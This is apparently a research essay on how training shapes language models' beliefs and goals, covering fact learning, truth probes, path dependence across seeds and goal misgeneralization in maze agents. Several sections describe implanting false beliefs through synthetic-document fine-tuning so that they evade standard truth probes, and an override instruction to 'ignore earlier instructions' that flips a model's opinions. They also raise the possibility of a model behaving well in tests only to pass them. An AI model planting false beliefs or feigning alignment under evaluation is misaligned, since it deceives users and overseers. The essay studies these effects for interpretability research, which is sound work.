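People who think studying the finished model is enough can accept most of these findings and reply that the original experiments were inadequate. Yavuz gives one of the clearest examples. He found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

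Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with the values they took on other questions about capitals, and the model's answers hardly changed. The neurons' values barely varied from one question to the next, so they couldn't have contained much information about Paris in particular. Setting them to zero had put the network in a state that never normally occurs. Saphra had warned about this kind of error, since an intervention can disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with the structure under study. But Yavuz found and corrected the error without looking at any training checkpoints.

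Makou and colleagues likewise exposed a false difference between circuits by testing each one on the other kinds of words. Tests on unfamiliar strings reveal the leftover shortcut in the bracket networks. Sutter and colleagues note that the trivial matches disappear if researchers allow only linear ones, although this works only if the network stores its information linearly.

The evidential claim is therefore hard to defend in its strongest form, that *no* study of the finished model could correct these errors. A weaker version is more plausible. There are too many possible experiments to run them all, and an investigator who doesn't suspect a leftover has no particular reason to try the inputs that would reveal it. Checkpoints can give the investigator reason to suspect one. Where they exist, using them takes little extra work, because the investigator only has to repeat an analysis that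 is already written.

Audits that give the training data to some investigators but not others test more directly whether such hints are useful. In the bridge case, a checkpoint at which the assistant still said "closed" would be a good reason to look for remnants of that belief. To find out whether any remnant still affects drivers, the investigator would have to question the finished model in as many unusual ways as possible.

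## How training produces, changes and overwrites beliefs

Researchers have followed individual facts, as well as grammar, through training, from before a model could recall them until after further training had erased them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest looking for internal links between a model's concepts. A model might produce "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because it links its concepts of Jordan and of a basketball player, or only because those words often occur together. Such a link is a plausible candidate for a standing belief. They also argue that such links coexist with cruder word-matching in the same model, so finding one mechanism doesn't rule out the other.

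### How a fact gets into the weights

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A model could not work out one attribute from the others, so it could get them right only by recalling them. The researchers tested each model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so remembering a sentence was not enough.

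The researchers compared the model's loss on the attribute words with that of an ideal model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, the ideal model would give each one a probability of 0.01. A model can achieve a lower loss than this only if it knows something about particular people.

The models quickly learned how common each answer was. Their loss then stayed for a long time at the level expected without knowledge of individual people, and the length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. The models began to connect people with their attributes only after the plateau.

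The model's attention patterns were still changing during the plateau, though. Zucchet and colleagues saved these patterns at several points in one model's training, then trained new models from scratch that used the saved patterns instead of their own. Patterns from after the plateau made the plateau disappear. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because the model had learned to attend to words that indicated the *type* of answer, such as a city or a date, and to neglect the person's name. It seems that a network must first learn to carry information from the name to the position where it predicts the answer. Until it does, training on its errors about the answer does little to improve what it stores about the person.

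Earlier researchers had already found the recall mechanism in finished models. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name, the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) work like a lookup table, and late attention heads pick out the attribute needed to complete the sentence. The checkpoints also show the order in which these parts develop. That order supports the explanatory claim because it helps explain why a model never learned a fact that was in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues think that models don't retain facts they see before the end of the plateau.

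Their finding about hallucination bears more on the evidential claim. As soon as the models learned facts about the people in their training data, they also began to give confident, wrong answers about people who had never appeared there. They were less confident about these people on average, but that doesn't show whether a particular answer is a guess. Suppose the navigation assistant says that a bridge in some small town is closed. If its training data never mention the bridge, it is probably guessing. An investigator would learn from the data that the answer has no basis, but might not be able to tell from the answer alone. On a purely dispositional view, the guess would still count as a belief if the assistant stuck to it.

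### What further training erases

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on a new set of people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. They learned the new facts with longer fine-tuning. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

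The models' attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so the route for recalling facts was still there. The researchers reproduced the main results in a tiny network with no attention, which suggests that the new facts had corrupted the lookup tables in the feed-forward layers. These were small networks learning arbitrary facts, and a large model might lose less during fine-tuning.

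This experiment counts against relying on training records alone. The records would show that a model had read about a person's birthplace many times, in many wordings, and an investigator might reasonably conclude that it knew the birthplace. Testing the finished model would show that it no longer did. The records would still help explain why, because testing alone may not distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it never learned.

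### Stable answers from changing parts

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 real facts through the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model. It used 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, and the finished model, which had trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. The model had to complete sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of". Most answers were places, and the rest were authors, film directors and chief executives.

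The model first got 80 per cent of the place questions right after 104 billion tokens, but needed 293 billion to do as well on names. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data containing more prominent people than prominent places. For names, the model often had the right answer among its ten most likely candidates before it ranked that answer first, so it is hard to say when a belief began. If the model gives the right director a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.3, it has some credence in the truth but would still answer wrongly.

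The researchers also traced which of the model's 1,024 attention heads contributed to its predictions. The number of active heads rose from 113 at the first checkpoint to 423 in the finished model. Heads with a general role had a 95 per cent chance of keeping it at the next checkpoint, compared with 48 per cent for heads that contributed only to particular answers. Many of these answer-specific heads stopped contributing, and others began to contribute to a whole class of facts, such as capital cities.

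The answer-specific heads at the last intermediate checkpoint overlapped little with those in the finished model, with a Jaccard index of about 0.2. More than two-thirds of training took place between those two measurements, so the change need not have happened at the very end. The feed-forward layers seemed to change less than the heads. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this could be partly an artefact, because they treated each feed-forward layer as one large unit and used a stricter threshold for counting it as contributing.

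The turnover makes little difference to a thought log, but it matters for mechanism logging because a map of the responsible heads in one checkpoint may be wrong for a later one. Investigators should therefore map the model they want to understand. Otherwise, the finding describes how recall develops, and doesn't reveal any belief that investigators would have missed if they had only questioned the finished model.

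### When true and false statements come apart

Linking Canada with Ottawa is different from representing the statement "Ottawa is Canada's capital" as true. The work on truth probes showed that trained models often do represent true and false statements differently. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines why training to predict text would produce this difference.

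Their answer is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second. To support this, they used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1 per cent of the events had certainly not happened, and such events appeared together in an article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is fairly weak support, because an article can mention an event that did not happen and still be true, for example by reporting that a meeting did not take place.

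They tested the idea on artificial sequences, each with a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can reduce its loss on the last item. When there are many possible attributes, the saving is

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

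Knowing whether a sequence is correct provides 1 bit of information if half the sequences are correct, but only about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, a small network learned to distinguish correct sequences from incorrect ones. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and for some time afterwards it predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was wrong. At around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident in its memorised answers when the first attribute was wrong.

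A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. Let $g(x)$ be the attribute that the network has memorised for subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject that attribute $y$ belongs to. When the network reads $x$ followed by $y$, it adds these terms to its activations:

$$\zeta = \left(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\right) + \left(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\right)$$

Each $e$ is a direction that stands for a subject, each $u$ is a direction that stands for an attribute as a possible output, and the coefficients are positive. If "Ottawa" follows "Canada", then $g(x) = y$ and $g^{-1}(y) = x$, so the terms partly cancel. The squared length of $\zeta$ is then

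$$(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)^2 + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)^2.$$

If "Rome" follows "Canada", nothing cancels and the squared length is

$$\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_2^2 + \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2,$$

which is larger by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$. The network next rescales its activations to a standard length. This turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can read, and makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair.

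"True" here means only that the input matches what the network has memorised, which is whatever appeared most often in the training data. If four thousand websites copied a hoax about the Marsh Street bridge, a network of this kind would treat the hoax as true.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar effects in ordinary language models. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Moving its activations towards the "true" side tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The team also measured how often checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B completed a fact correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false. A probe score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

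| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two abilities developed together much more than in the artificial case, perhaps because real training keeps introducing new facts. The researchers also found no evidence that rescaling produced the separation in Pythia. The simplified network is therefore best treated as showing one way a truth encoding could arise, as the researchers themselves say.

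An investigator with only the finished Pythia model could have trained the same probe and found the same separation. But the proposed origin of truth encodings suggests a limit on truth probes. If a model represents a statement as false because it conflicts with a memorised fact, the model has nothing to compare the statement with when it has memorised no relevant fact. The probe will still label the statement true or false, but the label may mean very little.

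The wording of the training text may matter too. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested three ways of separating true from false statements on four families of models, using statements that were less and less like pre-training text. According to its subtitle, representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance" to that text. Someone who could search the training data would have some idea where a truth probe is likely to fail. Without the data, an investigator can reword a statement in several ways and check whether the probe's output changes.

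### Swings between what is true and what sounds true

Pythia improved gradually with training, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found much less steady change in OLMo3 and Apertus, two newer families of open models. In one of their tests, they showed a model claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each with the correct label. They then asked about claims for which the obvious answer is wrong, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

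Performance on these claims rose and fell repeatedly during pre-training, while the loss and the scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable. Scores on other tests swung more widely. In one test, the answers to a series of sums happened to go up by one each time, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the pattern. The largest OLMo3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

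These swings were not momentary, since a single further training step barely changed a checkpoint's behaviour. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the problem without removing it. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which ones dominate. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that different mechanisms coexist in one model.

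The model may have represented the fact about Mercury correctly throughout and changed only in which rule it picked up from the labelled examples. Those examples fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true". Truth probes have the same ambiguity if researchers train them only on obvious cases.

Testing the finished model on surprising truths would show whether it accepts them. Comparing checkpoints also shows that the result may depend on exactly when training stopped, so it may not hold for the next version. Checkpoints can help predict the effects of post-training too. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training in mathematics to a checkpoint that had done well on their tests and a later one that had done badly. The earlier one then scored 36.3 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, against 29.8 per cent for the later one. This is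 useful to a developer deciding which checkpoint to build on. Someone who only wants to know what the finished model believes would do better to test it with more kinds of question.

### Facts that run in one direction

The order of words in the training text can also leave a gap in what a model knows. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. They fine-tuned language models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's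 son?"

The likely reason is that people write about Cruise far more often than about his mother, and usually mention him first. In the recall mechanism that Zucchet and colleagues describe, the network uses the name it has just read to look up stored information. This suggests that if training only rewards the network for naming the mother when given the son, it puts no pressure on the network to store anything about the son under the mother's name. Similarly, the edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome failed to mention the tower when the prompt began with Rome.

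It is less clear what a thought log should record about such a model. A person who believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother also believes that Cruise is her son, and we would hesitate to attribute one belief without the other. But people sometimes fail to recall a name they would recognise at once. Similarly, a model that can't produce "Tom Cruise" when asked about Pfeiffer might still accept the statement that he is her son. It would then be natural to say that the model has the belief but has trouble retrieving it.

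A network may be able to contain a reverse link, from an attribute back to its subject, without using it to produce an answer. In Ravfogel and colleagues' simplified network, the term $e_{g^{-1}(y)}$ is such a link. It helps the network detect false pairs, but it is in a part of the activations that does not feed into the output. Asking the network for the subject would therefore fail, while a probe could find the link. Whether large models have anything similar is an open question.

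The reversal curse strongly supports the explanatory claim, because the form of the training data explains a gap that would otherwise seem bizarre. It supports the evidential claim less strongly, because an investigator can find the gap without access to the data by asking the question both ways. Knowing that the son always came first in the data would only give the investigator a reason to try this.

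### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, then measured how deeply the model believed them. Some were plausible, such as an invented news event dated after the model's training data ended. Others were technical errors that sound reasonable, and the least plausible contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

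They compared three methods:

- *Prompting* puts the claim in the model's instructions. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
- *Mechanistic editing* changes selected weights directly, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the right temperature for baking a cake.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the claim is true. For each claim, the team used 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

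A model can repeat a claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues tested for three properties. Generality means the claim affects how the model does related tasks. For the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Robustness means the model maintains the claim when challenged, for instance when another model argues against it for four turns. Internal similarity means the model's activations for the claim resemble those for things it really knows.

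| Method | Affects related tasks | Survives challenge | Standard truth probe reads it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Synthetic documents worked much less well for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. For most other claims, the model's apparent belief fell only slightly when it was told that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. Longer reasoning didn't reduce it much either. In a test of six claims, another model, Qwen3-32B, sometimes cited 350°F as the usual advice but still settled on 450°F.

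Even prompting was usually enough to satisfy the standard truth probe, so Slocum and colleagues built a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 ordinary facts, and trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects. They tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five false claims about earlier events.

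Knowing how the model was trained helped investigators here. Slocum and colleagues trained the stricter probe on labelled examples of implanted falsehoods, so they had to know which claims they had implanted. An outsider with only a standard probe would have mistaken many of the same claims for ordinary knowledge. Someone with the model's weights might get around this by implanting some false claims in a copy and training a probe on those, but it is unclear how well that probe would detect falsehoods that came from someone else's documents.

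It is also unclear whether the stricter probe detects disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. So it may have detected a trace of how the model learned a claim, and a model can believe something it learned from an odd source. Slocum and colleagues say that a claim can be distinguishable from genuine knowledge without the model disbelieving it.

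All the synthetic documents endorsed their false claims, but real training text often mentions a claim to deny it. A model still has to learn the words of the claim to predict the words of the denial. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when training data conflict, models favour claims that occur often or come from sources that look trustworthy. These two tendencies can conflict when reliable sources keep debunking a popular myth. An investigator who only counted mentions of the Marsh Street closure could therefore get the assistant's belief wrong, even with the complete training data. The warning that came after fine-tuning had little effect on Llama, but we can't infer from this what a "false" label within the documents would have done.

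### Belief or role-play

A sceptic can object that all these tests measure how well a model acts as if it believed something. A model told to pretend that honey spoils quickly can pass a multiple-choice test for that belief, write a storage guide with early expiry dates, and defend the claim in an argument. We wouldn't say it believes the claim, because it is following an instruction to pretend. In Chalmers' terms, its attitude is closer to supposition than to belief.

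The robustness tests answer part of this objection. The prompted models often stopped asserting the claim under pressure, while those trained on synthetic documents usually didn't. But Slocum and colleagues wrote their prompts to persuade the model, and a direct instruction to pretend, whatever anyone says, could hold up much better. The fine-tuned models had no such instruction in their prompts, but fine-tuning may have taught them an equivalent one, such as to answer questions about cakes as if 450°F were correct. Some of the features that the stricter probe used to identify falsehoods become active for hypothetical scenarios. Slocum and colleagues note that the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals, which is roughly what the sceptic would expect.

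An interpretivist can reply that pretending to believe something differs from believing it only if the pretender would act differently in some situation. If a model always acts as if it has the belief, whatever the stakes and whoever is asking, the interpretivist will say that it does have it. The dispute is then about behaviour again, and an investigator can look for situations in which a pretender and a believer would act differently.

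One way to test whether a model is only pretending to believe a false claim is to give it a task in which acting on the claim could cause harm. Developers could train a navigation assistant on documents asserting that a badly damaged bridge is sound, then ask it to route a school bus. If the assistant was only pretending to believe the documents, its training to avoid harm might lead it to choose another road. But it could also avoid the bridge out of general caution about school buses, and models sometimes stay in a role even when the consequences would be harmful. The test is informative only in combination with others, such as checking whether the assistant also routes empty lorries away from the bridge.

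Training records could help here in a way they could not with the reversal curse. Two models might both say that cakes bake best at 450°F. One learned this from thousands of documents that presented it as fact, much as models learn most of what they know. The other learned it from conversations that rewarded it for pretending this was true, and now pretends without being told to. If the models differ on some test, investigators can find the difference without the records. Even if the models agree on every test anyone has thought to run, the records would still be a reason to think the first model is more likely to believe what it says.

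## Whether different training runs end in different beliefs and goals

Suppose developers train the navigation assistant twice on the same residents' posts, with the same objective, and change only the random seed. One assistant might come to believe that the Marsh Street bridge is closed, while the other merely learns to say so when a driver types "Marsh Street". If this can happen, an interpreter can't tell from even a complete description of the data and objective whether a given assistant believes the bridge is closed.

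Path dependence is the degree to which the finished model depends on the route training took and not only on the data and objective. The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggests that it could be high if the features a network learns early remove the pressure to learn others that would do the same job. The post also suggests that it could be low if abrupt changes late in training wipe out early structures, or if the data allow only one good solution.

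### What divergence would show

If path dependence is low, every run of the same training recipe produces a model with much the same beliefs and goals. Checkpoints and the order of the batches then add little to what an interpreter can learn from the recipe, or from another model made with it. If path dependence is high, the recipe is a poor guide to what any one model believes and wants, and the interpreter has to study that particular model.

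The finished weights may still be a good guide. Two models that respond differently to the same input must have different weights, so the difference is there to find. Even the order of two batches leaves a mark. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the loss on batches $A$ and $B$ at the starting weights, and let the matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe how those gradients change as the weights move. After one small step of size $\eta$ on each batch, the two possible orders give weights that differ by about

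$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \left(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B\right).$$

This difference is tiny for one pair of batches, but training has many steps, and later steps can enlarge it. *Commutator Memory* (2026) concerns models trained on one data source and then another. It describes a component of the weights that changes sign when the order of the two sources is reversed.

If path dependence were high, researchers could learn more about the finished model from checkpoints, because whatever they found in a checkpoint would probably persist. If it were low, a reorganisation late in training could erase what they had found.

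### Text classifiers that fell into clusters

In the classic experiments, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs in which the subject and object had swapped places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will get this wrong.

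Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same models. This is the study behind the example Saphra gave in The Gradient. They took pairs of finished models and blended their weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from one model into the other. For some pairs, the loss stayed low all the way. For others, it rose steeply in the middle. Grouping the models by these rises in loss gave two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammar, while those in the smaller mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words.

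Juneja and colleagues checked whether the models in the smaller cluster might just have needed more training, using classifiers trained to recognise paraphrases, which had also split into two clusters. With further training, some models near the boundary drifted towards the cluster that generalised better, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly settled in it.

These results are good evidence that the training objective and data do not always determine which rule a model learns. They also support studying finished models, because the researchers could largely predict a model's rule from its weights and its loss on *ordinary* sentences. But they needed many other finished models for comparison. An investigator with only one model would have had to think of testing it on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

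### Language models trained from scratch many times

Chance might matter less in pre-training than in fine-tuning, which uses little data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 complete pre-training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the starting weights and which data went into each batch.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for models of the same size, apart from two of the largest, whose loss had spiked during training. But models with similar accuracy often chose different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

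$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two models agree and $p_c$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

Some of the disagreements are probably between guesses rather than beliefs, because these models are small and get many questions wrong.

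Comparing the models' full probability distributions avoids part of this problem, because two models that are both unsure will look similar even if their top answers differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five of the ten runs at each size this way. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting text even as they grew apart. After about step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had started.

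Predictions of common words and grammatical words such as "the" converged most. Predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives converged less, and the models' predictions of rare words were less alike after training than before it. This matters for beliefs because a belief about the Marsh Street bridge would mostly affect the model's predictions of rare names and ordinary nouns.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a sharper split. To avoid training from scratch, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then trained the models on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the models with half a billion weights fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 per cent, the level of chance.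 With more than 20 per cent questions, all 80 reached roughly chance or better. Models three times the size also did so with only 10 per cent questions.

Zhao and colleagues describe such splits as models firmly knowing or not knowing something. But the models that scored near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, and may have shared many of the other models' beliefs. An interpreter who treated the scores as a measure of belief would overestimate how much beliefs differed between runs.

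### Stages in a different order

Post-training can also introduce path dependence. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so an earlier stage changes the data the model learns from.

The effects of different pre-training text can stay hidden until further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion weights and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pre-training. One copy read ordinary web text, and another read harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then trained them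 all on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy. When the researchers trained models on the safety text and a differently filtered set of web text in opposite orders, the safety text protected refusals only if it came last.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found something similar with opinions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in stages on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the mix of Democratic and Republican answers at each stage. They then tried to make the finished models switch sides. The table covers models that had two stages of training and ended up favouring Democratic answers. It gives the share of those answers that switched.

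| Side favoured after the first stage | Switched when told to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer | Switched when researchers partly undid the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neither | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

These models were trained on different data as well as in a different order, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of order. It does show that models with similar opinions can differ greatly in how readily they drop them under pressure. If that readiness is part of an attitude, these models don't have quite the same attitudes.

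An investigator could discover some of this by pressuring the finished model, as Liu and colleagues did with the instruction to switch. But undoing the last stage requires a copy of the weights from before it.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

The training data and objective can narrow down a system's goals even less than its beliefs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The agent would have earned full reward in every training maze whether its goal was to reach yellow things or to reach lines, so no one could tell from a record of the rewards which of these goals it had.

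The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, then tested whether each pursued color or shape by offering it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most of them strongly preferred the gem, which suggests that the usual goal was yellow things. Several had no preference, though they still found their way around well.

But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. This is probably because the agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to spot the yellow line in either channel. Agents that relied on the red channel couldn't easily see a green line and went for the gem, while those that relied on the green channel could see both objects and often chose the line.

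For many agents, then, neither "reach yellow things" nor "reach lines" described the goal well. Something like "reach what shows up in the green channel" would have been closer, but an interpreter is unlikely to think of it without knowing how the agents received images. Even this description is incomplete, because the channel an agent seemed to favour explained only about 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

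In a further experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Someone who trained ten agents would very probably not have found one like it.

Researchers can look for goals in a finished agent too. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent trained to reach cheese. In about 5,000 mazes, the agent had to choose between the cheese and the part of the maze where the cheese had been during training. A few features of the maze predicted its choice. The researchers also found internal representations of both goals and used them to steer the agent without retraining it. They didn't need checkpoints, but they knew to look for one of the two goals because they knew where the cheese had been during training.

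### Predicting goals from training

Developmental cognitive interpretability is a research agenda for predicting what an AI system will do in unfamiliar situations by modelling how training shapes its goals and other attitudes. It describes a system using a few cognitive constructs, such as goals, beliefs, preferences and motivations, which are hidden variables that summarise behaviour. They are justified by how well they predict behaviour, whether or not they match particular parts of the network. The similarly named developmental interpretability, which Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, instead studies how internal structure forms during training, often through sudden transitions.

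The main reason to model how an AI system's beliefs and goals change during training is that its behaviour at any one point can fit several motivations. For instance, a model may behave well in tests because it wants to behave well or because it wants to pass, and the situations that would distinguish these motivations may be too dangerous to try. Earlier stages of training can also influence what a model learns from later ones. If researchers knew the effect of each stage, they could combine these effects to predict the result of a sequence of stages that no one has run.

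The agenda's test of success requires researchers to predict a new system's behaviour from its training, without measuring the system itself. They may first fit their model to similar systems.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried this with 298 maze agents. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red diamond, or first one object and then another. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes the agents had never seen in training.

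They first asked whether the agents' choices were coherent enough to summarise with a score $s$ for each object, so that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

To predict the scores from training, Brown and Young gave each colour and shape a value and added the two to get an object's value. They then simulated training by raising the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value reached a target. In a simple version, all the values start at zero, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 2 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 2 because it is red. Red and cross each gain half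 of the remaining 2, so red rises to 3 and cross to 1.

The agent now values a red diamond at 5 and a red cross at 4, so it should choose the diamond about 73 per cent of the time, even though its latest training was on the cross. Reversing the order of the stages would reverse the preference. In the real agents, too, early values persisted, and when two goals shared a feature, the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

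The full method allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and it uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all the agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method. In these mazes, knowing what an agent had trained on was therefore important for predicting its preferences, and knowing the order was usually much less important.

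The experiment is encouraging for the agenda, but it doesn't show that finding an agent's goals requires knowing its training history. The scores that predicted 90 per cent of the held-out choices came from testing the finished agents. Predicting from training is most useful when the agent doesn't exist yet or testing it would be dangerous. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so they couldn't directly measure how often chance would have changed its preferences, as it did for the agents that learned to find a yellow line. And the agents were small networks with goals about coloured shapes, so the results may not extend to language models or to beliefs.

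### The case that the route hardly matters

Much of the evidence for path dependence comes from small models or small amounts of data, and the differences often shrink with scale. The larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, and the larger Qwen models split only when the data contained a much smaller share of questions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights had different starting weights and data orders, but their average scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. Lu and colleagues found that the last 500 million tokens had almost no effect once the model had already trained on about 4 trillion.

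Some apparent differences between runs are also noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. Across runs of the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Most of the variation therefore came from which questions were in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ.

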